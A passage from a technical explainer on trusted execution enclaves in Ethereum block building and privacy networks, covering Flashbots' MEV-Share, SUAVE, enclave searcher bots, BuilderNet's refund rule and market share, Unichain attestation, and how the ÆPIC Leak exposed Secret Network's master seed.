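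The winning searcher could not have known that 100 was the right number. The default hints don't even reveal whether Alice was buying or selling. As Flashbots' *Extending Sandboxes to New MEV Types* explains, searchers therefore have to submit large batches of trades covering various amounts and both directions. This approach is imprecise, and the algorithms it requires are expensive to adapt.

In 2025, two years after MEV-Share launched, Flashbots wrote that the system still avoided enclaves entirely. Flashbots received every order in full, and users had to trust it to publish only the hints they had chosen and not to trade on the rest. They also had to trust the builder, which needs the complete order to put it in a block. In December 2024 Flashbots moved its own block building to BuilderNet, which it had designed to run in enclaves, but this didn't protect the earlier steps. Searchers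 can't easily check how the refunds work. *How Informative Are MEV-Share Hints?*, a 2026 research proposal on Flashbots' forum, reports that they regard refund settlement as a trusted mechanism and don't assume that every builder supports it consistently.

### SUAVE, the plan to remove Flashbots from the middle

Flashbots had announced a plan to solve this problem before MEV-Share existed. *The Future of MEV is SUAVE*, from November 2022, proposed a separate blockchain, the Single Unifying Auction for Value Expression, that would collect orders for many other blockchains and let searchers and builders compete for them. The proposal was meant to counter concentration among builders. Five builders had produced 80% of Ethereum's blocks over the previous 30 days, and a builder with exclusive access to some order flow could keep outbidding everyone else.

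The plan had three stages:

- Centauri: an order-flow auction that relied on trust in Flashbots, plus a test network.
- Andromeda: the auction moves into SGX, and so does block building by centralised builders.
- Helios: many independent parties build blocks together, also in SGX.

A commenter in the forum thread on *The Future of MEV is SUAVE* objected that Flashbots was asking for trust while telling people they didn't need to give any, and that it might remain the coordinator far longer than intended. Flashbots replied that the point of SGX was to let anyone run the system without Flashbots having to keep a list of approved participants. It also predicted that if people ran enclaves on machines they could physically access, someone would probably exploit SGX's flaws sooner or later, and that SUAVE would need measures such as changing keys regularly to limit the damage.

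The commenter was right about the timing. Flashbots' *The MEVM, SUAVE Centauri, and Beyond* (2023) confirms that MEV-Share, the auction half of Centauri, stayed outside enclaves. For the test network, Flashbots extended Ethereum's programming environment with functions for handling private data and building blocks, so developers could write an auction as a smart contract. The private computation was to run on nodes operated by Flashbots or another company, which users would have to trust. Flashbots described this release as an "Ideal Functionality", the cryptographers' term for a perfectly honest mediator. It built the interface first and left the enclaves for the next release.

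Flashbots introduced enclaves in 2024 with the second test network, Toliman, whose nodes ran in TDX. *SUAVE Toliman Testnet* describes how an order-flow auction would work there. The user sends an encrypted order to a node. A contract inside the enclave extracts the hint, publishes it, and keeps the order in a private store. A searcher responds with a backrun, and the enclave combines it with the order and passes both to a builder. The procedure is nearly the same as MEV-Share's, except that the rule for what the node reveals is in a contract anyone can read, and with proper attestation users could check that the node runs that contract.

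The Toliman test network didn't get that far. Flashbots hosted it and kept private data for only two weeks. *Welcome to SUAVE* warned that the network was not yet fully confidential or secure. Its applications were demonstrations, such as a sealed auction for the right to write a short text into an Ethereum block. Flashbots' *Announcing Our New SUAVE Testnet* says Toliman was not the official launch and promises a third network, Proxima, with better use of TDX attestation.

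Flashbots seems to have stopped developing SUAVE. In April 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to SUAVE's main client as 4 December 2024, about a week after BuilderNet's launch. Flashbots now mentions SUAVE only in the history section of its website, but lists MEV-Share and BuilderNet among the products it maintains. So the general-purpose platform never went into regular use, and the parts that survived each do one job.

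### Searching in TDX

One of those parts, a system called bob (for "bottom of block"), began as an experiment in September 2024. *Searching in TDX*, by Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues, describes how it works. The builder lets outside bots see the results of a block while it is still being built, and the bots may add trades only at the end of the block.

The opportunity is a larger version of Alice's. Once a builder has put all its orders in sequence, prices on some exchanges will differ from those on others, and a bot could profit by trading between them in the block's remaining space. The builder usually doesn't have the best bots, and the searchers who do can't be allowed to see the block because it contains trades from users and rival searchers.

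Bakhtin and colleagues estimate that builders left $2.6 million of such arbitrage uncaptured in May 2024. The figure comes from a data set by LibMEV, a site that tracks MEV, and is the sum of the searcher's bid, the fees destroyed, and the searcher's profit for arbitrages that did not directly follow the trade that caused them. Searchers did capture this money, but only blindly or in a later block. The figure estimates what builders might have gained by letting bots look sooner. It covers a single month, and some of the money would presumably have remained out of reach.

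The first version of bob worked as follows:

1. Flashbots prepares a minimal virtual machine image that accepts remote logins only from one searcher's key. The searcher reads the source code and compiles the image, which takes between 20 minutes and a couple of hours.
2. Flashbots starts the image on a TDX machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The searcher compares the measurement that Azure reports with the one from its own build. If they match, it logs in and uploads its bot.
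3. When the searcher is ready, Flashbots cuts the login connection and the builder starts streaming data. The bot doesn't receive the transactions themselves. It gets a list of every contract balance or other stored value that the draft block would change, with the new values.
4. The bot calculates its trades and sends them to the builder, which adds those that don't conflict to the end of its latest draft.
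5. The bot's logs reach the searcher two minutes later, after about ten more blocks.
6. For maintenance, Flashbots stops the stream, waits, and restores the login.

In the example with Alice, the stream would show that the first exchange now holds $1,250 and 800 tokens. The bot could immediately calculate that it should move 100 tokens, without needing a batch of guesses. It also couldn't sandwich Alice, because its trade can only come after everything else in the block.

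### How each side is protected from the other

This arrangement differs from the mediator in the first section, where the parties agreed on a function f and everyone could read it. Here the searcher's program p is itself a secret input. The function that both sides agree on is just

f(x, p) = p(x),

which means "run the searcher's program on the builder's data and give the builder the result". The builder can't examine p to see what it reveals about x. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* notes that for this reason the strategy can't be part of the enclave's measurement. Attestation covers only the environment that surrounds the bot, so everything depends on how few exits that environment has.

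The searcher's side is easier to protect. TDX encrypts the bot's memory, and the image lets only the searcher log in, so neither Flashbots nor the builder can read the strategy. The searcher still has to trust Intel and, in this set-up, Microsoft, because the measurement comes from a virtual security chip that Azure provides.

The builder's side depended much more on Flashbots in the first version. The firewall that blocked the bot's other connections was a setting in the Azure account, outside the TDX machine, and Flashbots also enforced the delay on the logs. A builder could not verify either from a quote. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a builder doesn't need to trust Flashbots for this if it operates the TDX machine itself, because it then controls the firewall around its own data, while TDX still hides the bot from it.

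A searcher with full control of the virtual machine could have switched off any restrictions inside the image, so Flashbots' second version gives the searcher an account without administrator rights. Flashbots' *Bob V2 Image Guide* explains that the firewall, the delay and the switch between production and maintenance are now inside the image, where the searcher can't change them. They are therefore part of the measurement, and builders and their users can check them through attestation, as searchers do. In *TEE-Enforced Data Clean Room*, a set of slides on the project, Mahhouk suggests the same design for banks that want to analyse data together and for running AI on sensitive data.

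The logs are a compromise between secrecy and debugging. These bots run modified Ethereum nodes and have to cope with badly behaved tokens, so their owners need to see what went wrong. But a bot can write anything it has seen into a log, so the stream stays secret for only two minutes. That is long enough for trades that made it into the block, which are public by then, but the logs can also expose failed trades that would otherwise have stayed private. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore ask builders to remove the addresses of known searchers and builders from the stream. The bot, and later its owner, should see where prices ended up but not who traded, in what order, or how much they bid.

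### Results and the move to individual orders

The trading firm nuConstruct put its whole bot, one of the leading ones for this kind of arbitrage, into TDX without changing its code. When Bakhtin and colleagues wrote, 440 of the bot's bundles had made it into blocks, at a rate equivalent to the one outside the enclave. This is good evidence that TDX is fast enough, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.6 million the bot recovered. Searchers also had to pay roughly $800 to $5,000 a month for the machines.

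Flashbots next wanted to show enclave bots individual orders, so that the bots could trade directly behind each one and MEV-Share users could get better refunds. *Extending Sandboxes to New MEV Types* explains why the existing design would not be safe for this. Suppose a bot sees Alice's order and can tell from a simulation roughly where in the block it will go. The bot waits for another order that will probably execute before hers, such as a tiny one from Bob. It then submits two backruns, one that buys tokens behind Bob's order and one that sells them behind Alice's. Each backrun obeys the rules, but together they sandwich Alice's order. With the numbers from the first section, the bot makes $96 and Alice loses a third of her tokens, even though no information leaves the enclave.

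Flashbots considered allowing each bot only one trade per exchange in a block, or limiting the prices at which it could trade, but both rules would also block a lot of harmless arbitrage. It preferred to prevent the bot from keeping information from one order to the next. The searcher would set up its software once, and the system would start a fresh copy for every order and discard it afterwards.

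Flashbots wanted to start a copy of a program in about 10 milliseconds. Standard container software, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, takes half a second or more, and restoring a saved copy takes at least 100 milliseconds. Splitting off a copy of a running process takes less than one millisecond, but Flashbots thought it would be very hard to isolate such copies while still giving searchers a full Linux system. The most promising option was to use the low-level part of the container software directly, which can reach the 10-millisecond target, and perhaps keep some copies ready.

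A bot that starts from scratch each time also needs current prices from outside exchanges, but it can't have an internet connection. Flashbots' solution is a second, permanent program that fetches prices and puts them in a shared store. That program must not be able to detect when the isolated bot reads from the store, because the timing could reveal which orders had come in, and the program could pass this on. Signal had to close a very similar leak in its contact lookup.

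Flashbots began showing individual live orders to bots in enclaves on 2 September 2025, with four searchers taking part, according to *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* (2025). The bots see orders only from users who choose fast mode, a setting that sends orders to more builders and gives proposers a larger share of the refund. They receive every field of the order except the signature, while all other searchers still get only hints. Flashbots did not say in the announcement whether it restarts the bots between orders, so it's unclear how it deals with the sandwich attack that it had previously described.

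Fast-mode users also gave up some privacy. Before the change, Flashbots promised never to reveal the full contents of an order that failed. Now the searchers behind the enclave bots can read such orders after five minutes, to help them debug their software. Flashbots has normally stopped trying to place the order by then, but the user may still want to make the same trade.

Flashbots said it would measure the results and adjust the feature. BuilderNet has taken its block-building nodes out of enclaves while it changes its security model, but it says its backrunning and routing services still run in them.

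## Building Ethereum blocks inside enclaves

Flashbots' enclave bots see a builder's orders only under tight restrictions, but the builder has to see everything. It looks for the most valuable block by running pending transactions in many combinations, which it can't do without reading them. A searcher would struggle to prove that the builder had copied its trade, because an order the builder suppressed looks the same from outside as one that lost to a higher bid. When BuilderNet launched, it told searchers that getting a bundle into an Ethereum block meant trusting a third party or running their own builder.

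A block-building program running inside an enclave can read the orders without revealing them to its operator. The program's code is public, unlike that of the searchers' bots, so senders can check that it doesn't copy trades or favour its owner.

### The SGX builder of March 2023

Flashbots first ran a builder in SGX on machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Flashbots' *Block building inside SGX* reports that the builder started on Sepolia, a test network whose currency is worthless, with 2 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On Ethereum's main network, it used 48 cores, 384 gigabytes of memory and a 2-terabyte disk for data that didn't fit in memory. It built its first block there, number 16,813,125, on 14 March 2023.

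The main difficulty was the size of the database. A builder needs the current state of every account and contract, and the database holding this and the chain's history took up about a terabyte. The enclave had to encrypt and copy all of it at every start, which took about 4.5 hours. Gramine, the software that lets ordinary Linux programs run in SGX, crashed when handling a full terabyte. Flashbots avoided this by leaving the oldest data outside the enclave, which halved the amount inside.

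Once running, the builder processed about 150 million gas per second, half the speed of a builder outside SGX. (Gas is Ethereum's unit of computation, and a full block then held 30 million.) At that speed, it could test about 60 full blocks in the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks, while a competitor on an ordinary server could test about 120. Flashbots suspected the slowdown came from the builder's programming language, Go, which calls the operating system in a way that is slow inside an enclave.

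The privacy was also incomplete. Flashbots had not yet dealt with side channels, such as the memory-access patterns that Signal's engineers worked to hide, or with covert channels, in which a program leaks data through its use of resources. Flashbots could reproduce the builder's own code exactly, but not Gramine or some of the system libraries, so anyone who checked the measurement had to trust those. Users also couldn't send bundles directly to the enclave yet, because their encrypted connections would have to end inside it, where no outside filter could stop spam.

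### The move to TDX

TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so Flashbots no longer needed Gramine. Flashbots built its first block in TDX on 30 April 2024, according to its *First blocks built inside TDX*, and found that TDX seemed to add very little overhead. Flashbots' *Building Secure Ethereum Blocks on Minimal Intel TDX Confidential VMs* describes an image built around the open-source programs rbuilder, which assembles blocks, and Reth, which keeps track of the Ethereum ledger. Flashbots stayed with Azure partly because it has data centres in many places, and partly for the assurance that the machines were in them.

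Seven months later, this work became BuilderNet. Flashbots launched it with Nethermind, which develops Ethereum software, and Beaverbuild, which was then one of the two largest builders. Each of the three runs copies of the same builder.

### How a sender checked a BuilderNet node

BuilderNet's nodes ran in TDX from the launch until some time in 2026. A searcher or wallet that wanted to send orders to one could check it as follows:

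1. The sender, or an auditor it trusts, compiles the published source code and compares the measurements with the official ones. For version 1.6, from December 2025, the instructions from BuilderNet (2025) come to five commands.
2. An operator starts the image on a TDX machine, which measures the boot loader, the kernel and the services. The sample list of expected values from BuilderNet has three entries for Azure.
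3. The node creates a key pair and a certificate for encrypted connections. The private key never leaves the virtual machine.
4. The sender connects to a special port, where the node presents its attestation while the two sides set up the connection. This technique goes by the name of attested TLS, or aTLS. If the measurements match the published list, the sender downloads the node's certificate over this connection.
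5. From then on the sender uses ordinary encrypted connections and accepts only that certificate.

The special software is needed only in step 4. After that, any standard web client will do.

Until May 2025, a BuilderNet node made a new certificate every time its service restarted, and senders had to fetch it again. Version 1.4 made the certificates persistent (BuilderNet, 2025). This is more convenient, but a key that survives a restart has to be stored, so senders also depend on the storage releasing it only to approved software. SGX sealing involves the same trade-off.

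In August 2025 the project's developers published a proposal, "Moving away from aTLS", which is listed in BuilderNet's *Resources*. A later version of the BuilderNet node page replaces the original checking tool with a new one, but the sender still compares the node's measurements with the published list and receives a certificate. Flashbots' forum index, *trusted execution*, lists another redesign of the protocol, for scale and performance, in June 2026.

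### Shared orders and coordinated bids

A node passes every order it receives to all the other nodes and to the rbuilder program on its own machine. All the nodes then assemble blocks with the same default algorithm. The BuilderNet team confirmed both points in 82y31's *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, a thread on Flashbots' forum. Because the nodes share orders, a sender doesn't have to guess which operator will win the next block, but an attacker who breaks into one node can read the orders sent to all of them.

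The nodes don't bid against each other. Suppose their best block is worth $100 and the highest outside bid is $70. If the nodes competed, they could push the price close to $100, and almost all the money would go to the proposer. By coordinating, they can win with a little over $70 and have nearly $30 left for the people who sent the orders. In an ordinary auction, this would be called a bidding ring. BuilderNet argued at its launch that proposers weren't getting this money anyway, because builders already kept nearly 1,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) a week and returned almost all of it to clients with exclusive deals.

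The finished block then leaves the enclave and goes to a relay, an intermediary that checks blocks and passes the best bid to the proposer. A participant in the discussion of Flashbots' *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings* pointed out that relays run entirely outside enclaves. A relay's operator can therefore read private orders before they become public, including orders in blocks that lose the auction. In 2023 Flashbots had hoped that enclave builders might make relays unnecessary, since an enclave could prove that a block was valid and its bid was real.

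### The refund rule, worked for three bundles

BuilderNet divides the remaining money by a rule that Flashbots first published for its own builder. Flashbots' *Gas fee refunds* calls it the flat tax rule. Let v(T) be the value of the best block that the builder can make from the set T of all bundles, bᵢ the payment that bundle i offers, and c the amount that goes to the proposer. The contribution of bundle i is

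μᵢ = min{ bᵢ, v(T) − v(T without i) },

and its refund is

φᵢ = (μᵢ ÷ Σμⱼ) × min{ v(T) − c, Σμⱼ },

where Σμⱼ is the sum of all the contributions. If enough money remains after the proposer's payment, every sender gets back its full contribution. Otherwise, everyone gets the same fraction of it.

Suppose searchers A and B want the same arbitrage, which only one of them can have. A offers $60 for it and B offers $50. Searcher C offers $40 for an unrelated trade. The best block contains A and C and is worth $100. Without A, the builder would use B and C and get $90, so A contributes $10. Without B, the block would still be worth $100, so B contributes nothing. Without C, the block would be worth $60, so C contributes $40.

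| Bundle | Payment offered | Contribution | Refund if the proposer gets $70 | Refund if the proposer gets $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $10 | $6 | $10 |
| B | $50 (not included) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $40 | $40 | $24 | $40 |

If the proposer gets $70, $30 remains to cover contributions of $50, so each sender gets back 60% of its contribution. A pays $54 and C pays $16. If the proposer gets $40, $60 remains. A gets back $10 and pays $50, exactly the amount it needed to beat B. C pays nothing, and BuilderNet keeps the remaining $10.

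In the second case A has no reason to bid less than the trade is worth to it. It would pay $50 whether it offered $60 or $80, much as in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. But A can gain by bidding less when there isn't enough money to refund every contribution in full. If A had offered only $51 in the first case, the block would have been worth $91, leaving $21 for refunds. A's contribution would have been $1 out of a total of $41, and its refund about $0.51, so it would have paid $50.49 instead of $54. C would have paid the difference. A can't do this reliably, because the enclave hides B's bid, but it can guess. *Boost+* (2026), which proposes a different auction design, criticises BuilderNet for having no formal mechanism that aligns the participants' incentives.

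The rule treats bundles with the same signature as if they did not compete, so a searcher's own alternative offers don't reduce its refund. Flashbots also had to stop searchers from pretending to be several people. Suppose A splits its trade into two $30 bundles under different names, and the builder can't combine either with B. If the builder removes either half, it will switch to B and lose $10, so each half seems to contribute $10, even though together they contribute only $10. A further condition, the identity constraint, stops any group of senders from receiving more than they jointly contribute.

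In the forum thread, a user asked what happens if A bids $100 and B bids $99 for the same arbitrage, and BuilderNet wins with a payment of $81. Under the formula, A gets back $1 and BuilderNet keeps the other $18. The user had suspected this, but the team had not replied to the question. To apply the rule, BuilderNet has to archive the orders and recalculate the best block without each one. It originally paid refunds every few months. Later it added delayed refunds, which let senders accumulate a balance and save the transaction fee on each payment.

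### The operating record

BuilderNet produced its first Ethereum block on 12 November 2024, during a test period, and opened to the public on 26 November. On 6 May 2025, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025), Beaverbuild closed its own builder and began moving its clients to BuilderNet. Beaverbuild had run Ethereum's largest builder since 2022, so this was by far BuilderNet's biggest gain.

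The most serious operating problem reported in the project's updates came from its cloud provider, Azure. In 2025 Azure forced the operators to move to a new generation of TDX machines, and the nodes became much slower. Flashbots called Azure's support "somewhat Kafkaesque" and started testing machines at Google, OpenMetal and OVH. It also rewrote the program that distributes orders between nodes. A BuilderNet page lists one Flashbots node with a web address that indicates it runs in Google's cloud in Tokyo.

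BuilderNet's notice that its nodes no longer run in enclaves is undated. The change probably came after 11 August 2026, when Flashbots was still promising, in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), to patch the nodes' hosts against two new TDX flaws. While the nodes run outside enclaves, senders have to trust the operators not to read their orders, as they had to trust any builder before 2024.

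### Unichain and attestation on a blockchain

Flashbots has also put a builder in TDX for Unichain, a blockchain from Uniswap Labs that executes its own transactions and posts the results to Ethereum. Such networks, called rollups, usually have a single operator, the sequencer, who orders all transactions. Traders there can't switch to a competing builder, so they have even more reason to want proof of how the sequencer behaves. Flashbots' Rollup-Boost software lets the sequencer get its blocks from an enclave. Flashbots announced the Unichain builder on 2 May 2025, and Uniswap Labs promised that the builder would order transactions fairly and protect users from MEV. *Boost+* reports that Base, another rollup, has also adopted Rollup-Boost.

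BuilderNet's senders each had to check a node for themselves. On Unichain a smart contract does the checking, using a system called Flashtestations. Flashbots describes the steps:

1. The builder starts in TDX and generates a key pair, which also gives it an address on the blockchain.
2. It obtains a quote that contains its measurements and this address.
3. It submits the quote to a registry contract, which verifies it and records the address.
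4. The contract combines the measurements into a single identifier, the workload ID. A separate policy lists the IDs of approved code and settings.
5. Only a builder on that list can attach a valid proof to its blocks.

Anyone can later look up which blocks carry a proof, without connecting to the builder. A proof shows which approved program made the block, but not whether that program orders transactions fairly. Whoever controls the policy decides which programs to approve. A quote signed with a stolen attestation key would also pass the contract's check. The analyst Daniel Shapiro, quoted by Blockworks, listed heavy reliance on these enclaves among Unichain's risks.

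### What the approved operators still decide

BuilderNet is meant to let anyone run a node, but so far operators have needed permission and have had to use approved cloud providers. Flashbots cited the cloud provider rule in its reply to a laboratory attack on the hardware. In August 2026, researchers still described only the three founding operators. Running a node brings no income, as the BuilderNet team acknowledged in the forum thread, so few companies have a reason to apply.

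Each operator chooses which addresses to exclude from its own blocks, for example to comply with sanctions. The other operators still receive orders from those addresses and may include them. If BuilderNet wins 30% of all blocks, its three operators win equally often, and only one of them accepts a certain address, that address can get into one Ethereum block in ten through BuilderNet, with an average wait of about two minutes. This is better than a single builder that refuses the address outright, but it works only if at least one operator has a different policy.

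Operators also control the running machine. From version 1.2, in February 2025, they could restart services, reboot the node, and switch on a debugging login that was off by default, according to BuilderNet (2025). The node also fetched settings from a central service called BuilderHub. Measurements taken at boot can't show what an operator or BuilderHub changes afterwards, unless the software records those changes too. In its August 2026 notice, Flashbots reasoned that the new flaws did not affect BuilderNet because the system had no untrusted users with special privileges. That reasoning holds only while senders trust the operators.

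Several other functions were centralised from the start, including the entry point for transactions and data storage. In September 2025, the development work Flashbots listed included automatically transferring the builder's earnings to a multisig, a wallet that several people control jointly. The enclave can calculate a refund correctly, but the people who hold the keys to that wallet have to pay it.

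### Have the enclaves reduced concentration?

BuilderNet's founders wanted to break up a market in which two companies built about 90% of Ethereum's blocks. The shares since then come from several sources and cover periods of different lengths:

| Date | Titan | Beaverbuild or BuilderNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 87.7% together with Beaverbuild | | Zhang and colleagues |
| Spring 2025 | About 40% | Beaverbuild, about 40% | Rosenmayr and Samadi |
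| January 2026 | | BuilderNet, 25.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2026, about one day | 50.6% | BuilderNet, 29.9% | Rated |

The first and third rows are from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*. The second is from Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*. Their firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company. The last row is a snapshot of about 7,000 blocks from *PBS Landscape*, a public dashboard by Rated. Talos' *State of the Network 356* (2026) puts Titan at 47.6%, with BuilderNet second.

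Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. In September 2024 the result was at least 2 × 0.4385² ≈ 0.38, the value if the two leaders had equal shares. Rated's snapshot gives about 0.37, or 0.31 if BuilderNet's three operators count as separate builders of equal size. Counting them separately makes sense for censorship, because each has its own policy, but not for prices, because they run the same code on the same orders and coordinate their bids. For prices, then, the market is about as concentrated as it was before BuilderNet.

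The money is distributed less evenly than the blocks. Rosenmayr and Samadi measured builder surplus, the amount a builder has left after paying the proposer but before paying any later refunds. In August 2026 Titan built about half the blocks but had 80–85% of the surplus. They trace much of this to Beaverbuild's move to BuilderNet. Its clients were free to follow, but many of the valuable ones didn't stay. The trading bot Maestro followed at first but began to prefer Titan around February 2026. jaredfromsubway, a sandwich bot that had worked exclusively with Beaverbuild, began sending its bundles to all the large builders. It now accounts for more than 21% of the value of blocks at Titan's main competitors. BuilderNet's enclaves hid private orders from its operators, but they didn't stop a bot from sandwiching trades it found in the public pool and sending BuilderNet the result.

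Exclusive deals, which BuilderNet set out to make pointless, are still common. Zhang and colleagues examined two years of transactions up to August 2025 and found that 75 exclusive streams of orders supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. Four of the seven largest payers of priority fees in Rosenmayr and Samadi's data seem to send their orders only to Titan. BuilderNet also appears to have one such relationship, with SCP, the trading firm behind Beaverbuild.

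Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest that clients left because BuilderNet's operators had to run Flashbots' standard code and couldn't offer custom services, and perhaps because its enclaves were slower. Their investment in Titan's parent is a reason for caution about this explanation, but the data on who sends orders where is public. They did not measure delays directly, but they note that when the Flashbots node bid more than a block was worth, it often lost over $100. A slow node could overbid by accident if it failed to lower its bid in time. The other two operators' nodes share the same orders and have similar delays, yet they lost far less, so Flashbots' bidding strategy probably played a part.

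Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that Ethereum's builder market tends to concentrate whatever hardware builders use. A builder that wins more blocks attracts more orders, which help it win still more. In their data, BuilderNet's mix of orders was almost identical to Beaverbuild's, so they conclude that BuilderNet took over an incumbent's share without restoring competition. They also think the enclave requirement makes it harder for new builders to enter.

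Privacy from the builder's operator was evidently not enough to keep the largest clients. Now that BuilderNet's nodes run outside enclaves, its market share should help show why they left. Some should return if they left mainly because of delays, but the change should make little difference if they wanted custom services.

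## Secret Network's shared master key and its exposure in 2022

BuilderNet has to hide most orders for only a few seconds, but Secret Network's users want their balances and transfer histories to stay private for years. The consensus seed, the master secret that all the network's enclaves share, protects these records. In October 2022, academic researchers told SCRT Labs, the company that develops Secret Network, that they had extracted the seed.

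### The consensus seed and the keys derived from it

Every node runs every contract, so each node's enclave needs to decrypt the same inputs and stored data. An earlier design used a separate node to manage the keys. *Secret Contracts on Enigma Blockchain*, a design post that uses the network's former name, explains that a shared key avoids relying on such a node but increases the damage if someone breaks an enclave.

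Secret Network's Graypaper describes how the shared key came about. The first node's enclave generated a random 256-bit number, the consensus seed, before the chain started. Every enclave that holds the seed feeds it into a key-derivation function, which turns one secret into several that look unrelated. Three of the results matter here:

- The seed-exchange key lets existing enclaves pass the seed to new ones.
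- The input/output key decrypts the messages that users send to contracts.
- The state key is the starting point for the keys that encrypt contracts' stored data.

Anyone who learns the seed can compute all three keys, but the derivation is one-way, so knowing the state key doesn't reveal the seed.

The enclave makes a separate storage key for each item of data by combining the state key with a key that belongs to the contract and the name of the item. This stops one contract from reading another's data. Someone who has the seed can still read it, because every input to these keys comes from the seed or from the blockchain's own records.

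### How a user encrypts to the network

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob through a private token contract. Her wallet has to encrypt the payment so that any of the network's enclaves can read it but their operators can't. It uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two parties derive the same secret while sending each other only public numbers. Here is a version with small numbers, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

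1. The enclaves' private input/output key is 6. The network published the matching public key when it launched: 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. Alice's wallet picks a private number, 15, and computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2. It derives an encryption key from this 2 and encrypts the payment.
3. The wallet posts the encrypted payment on the blockchain together with its own public number, 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
4. Each enclave computes 19⁶ mod 23, which is also 2, and can decrypt the payment.

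An observer sees only the 8 and the 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 6 by trial and error, but the real system uses the elliptic curve Curve25519, which makes that search infeasible.

The blockchain permanently stores the encrypted payment and Alice's public number, 19. Alice's wallet can forget her private number, 15, but the enclaves have to keep theirs, 6. Anyone who learns the enclaves' number years later can compute the shared key, 2, and read Alice's payment, and can do the same for every other user. The sender's address was always public, so decryption mainly adds the recipient and the amount. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* confirms that the network had never changed its seed before the upgrade that followed the 2022 extraction. A single number could therefore decrypt everything back to the start of the chain.

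### How a new node receives the seed

A node that wants to join generates a registration key pair inside its enclave and obtains an attestation report from Intel. The operator posts the report and the public key in a transaction. The enclaves already on the network check that the report is valid and that the new enclave has the same measurement as theirs. They then perform another Diffie–Hellman exchange, between the network's seed-exchange key and the new node's registration key, and use the result to encrypt the seed. The encrypted copy goes on the blockchain, where only the new enclave can decrypt it. That enclave then seals the seed to the machine's disk, so the node doesn't have to request it again after a restart.

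Secret Network ties the sealed file to the program's signer, which makes upgrades easier. *Network level*, Secret Network's page on the design's known weaknesses, acknowledges that SCRT Labs, as the signer, could therefore obtain the seed without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

In 2022 almost anyone with the right processor could run a node and receive the seed, the network's master key, without approval. An operator who wanted to propose blocks had to be among the 80 with the largest deposits, which according to van Schaik and colleagues took at least 38,692 SCRT, the network's currency, or about $35,100. Nodes that didn't propose blocks received the same seed, and *SGX.Fail*, a set of slides by Genkin and Garman on the same research, puts the fee for registering one at 1 SCRT, less than a dollar. The network allowed this deliberately, because block explorers and other services for developers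 need to query the encrypted data.

Other designs limit this exposure. The makers of Oasis, a rival network, say it restricts confidential work to nodes elected to particular committees. This is a competitor's description of its own product, but the principle is sound because an attacker has fewer machines to choose from. Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024) also conclude from Secret Network's case that such systems should divide up their secrets and change their keys.

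### Why broken enclaves threatened privacy but not balances

Secret Network's validators, the nodes that vote on blocks, reach agreement through a protocol called Tendermint, which runs outside the enclaves. If an attacker broke the enclave on one validator and made it report that a contract had paid the attacker a million tokens, the other validators would run the same transaction, get a different result, and reject the false one. The attacker would need validators with more than two thirds of the votes to get it accepted. Guy Zyskind, the chief executive of SCRT Labs, told The Block that the network intentionally relied on SGX only for privacy (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022). Van Schaik and colleagues agree that an attacker who broke SGX could not have stolen funds or created tokens.

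For privacy, one broken machine is enough. If 100 operators each have an independent 1% chance of losing the seed, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If those 100 operators had equal votes and one reported a false result, the others would outvote it 99 to 1. This example overstates the protection that voting gives, because a processor flaw affects every machine with that processor at once.

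Money and privacy are also not completely separate. Some tokens on Secret Network carry a hidden payload, such as an access key, and whoever can read the payload can use it. Someone with the master key could also read pending trades and front-run them, as the bot did to Alice on the public exchange in the first section. The Graypaper had promised that a private exchange would make front-running impossible.

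### ÆPIC Leak

A flaw in Intel's processors exposed the seed. *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) traced it to the part of the processor that manages interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause one task and attend to another. Software controls this part by reading and writing certain addresses as if they were ordinary memory. Each location takes up 16 bytes, but only the first 4 have a defined meaning, and Intel tells programmers in its manual not to touch the other 12.

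On the affected chips, a program that read those 12 bytes anyway received data left over in a small buffer. The processor uses this buffer to move data between two of its caches, and it didn't clear the buffer before answering the read. The leftover data could include an enclave's data in readable form, because enclave data is encrypted only in main memory.

With ÆPIC Leak, the processor returned secret data directly, whereas most attacks of this kind have to infer it, for example from how long an operation takes. Borrello and colleagues extracted encryption keys from enclaves within seconds, including the keys that SGX uses for sealing and attestation. An oblivious algorithm like Signal's would not have prevented this, because it hides which memory addresses a program reads but not the data stored there.

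Only software with administrator rights could read these addresses. On an ordinary computer this makes the flaw almost harmless, because an administrator can read everything anyway. Intel's security notice, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), rated the flaw as medium, with a score of 6.0 out of 10 that takes into account the high privileges an attacker needs. In a network of enclaves, every operator already has those privileges on their own machine, and operators are the people the enclaves are meant to keep out. Customers who rent a virtual machine in the cloud couldn't reach the addresses, although the cloud provider's administrators plausibly could.

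Borrello and colleagues mentioned Signal's contact discovery as another possible target. A successful attack on it would have been serious, but would mainly have exposed address books processed during the attack, since the service doesn't need to keep them. Secret Network's enclaves, by contrast, all held a key to two years of stored records.

### Registering first and extracting later

Secret Network's community initially believed that ÆPIC Leak didn't affect the network. The documentation required nodes to have a server feature missing from the chips Borrello and colleagues had attacked directly. Van Schaik and colleagues looked for a machine that met this requirement and might still be vulnerable. They bought a small Hewlett Packard server with a Xeon E-2334, which is sold as a server processor but shares its design with desktop chips. They later learned that the documentation was wrong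 and that the network also accepted machines that weren't servers.

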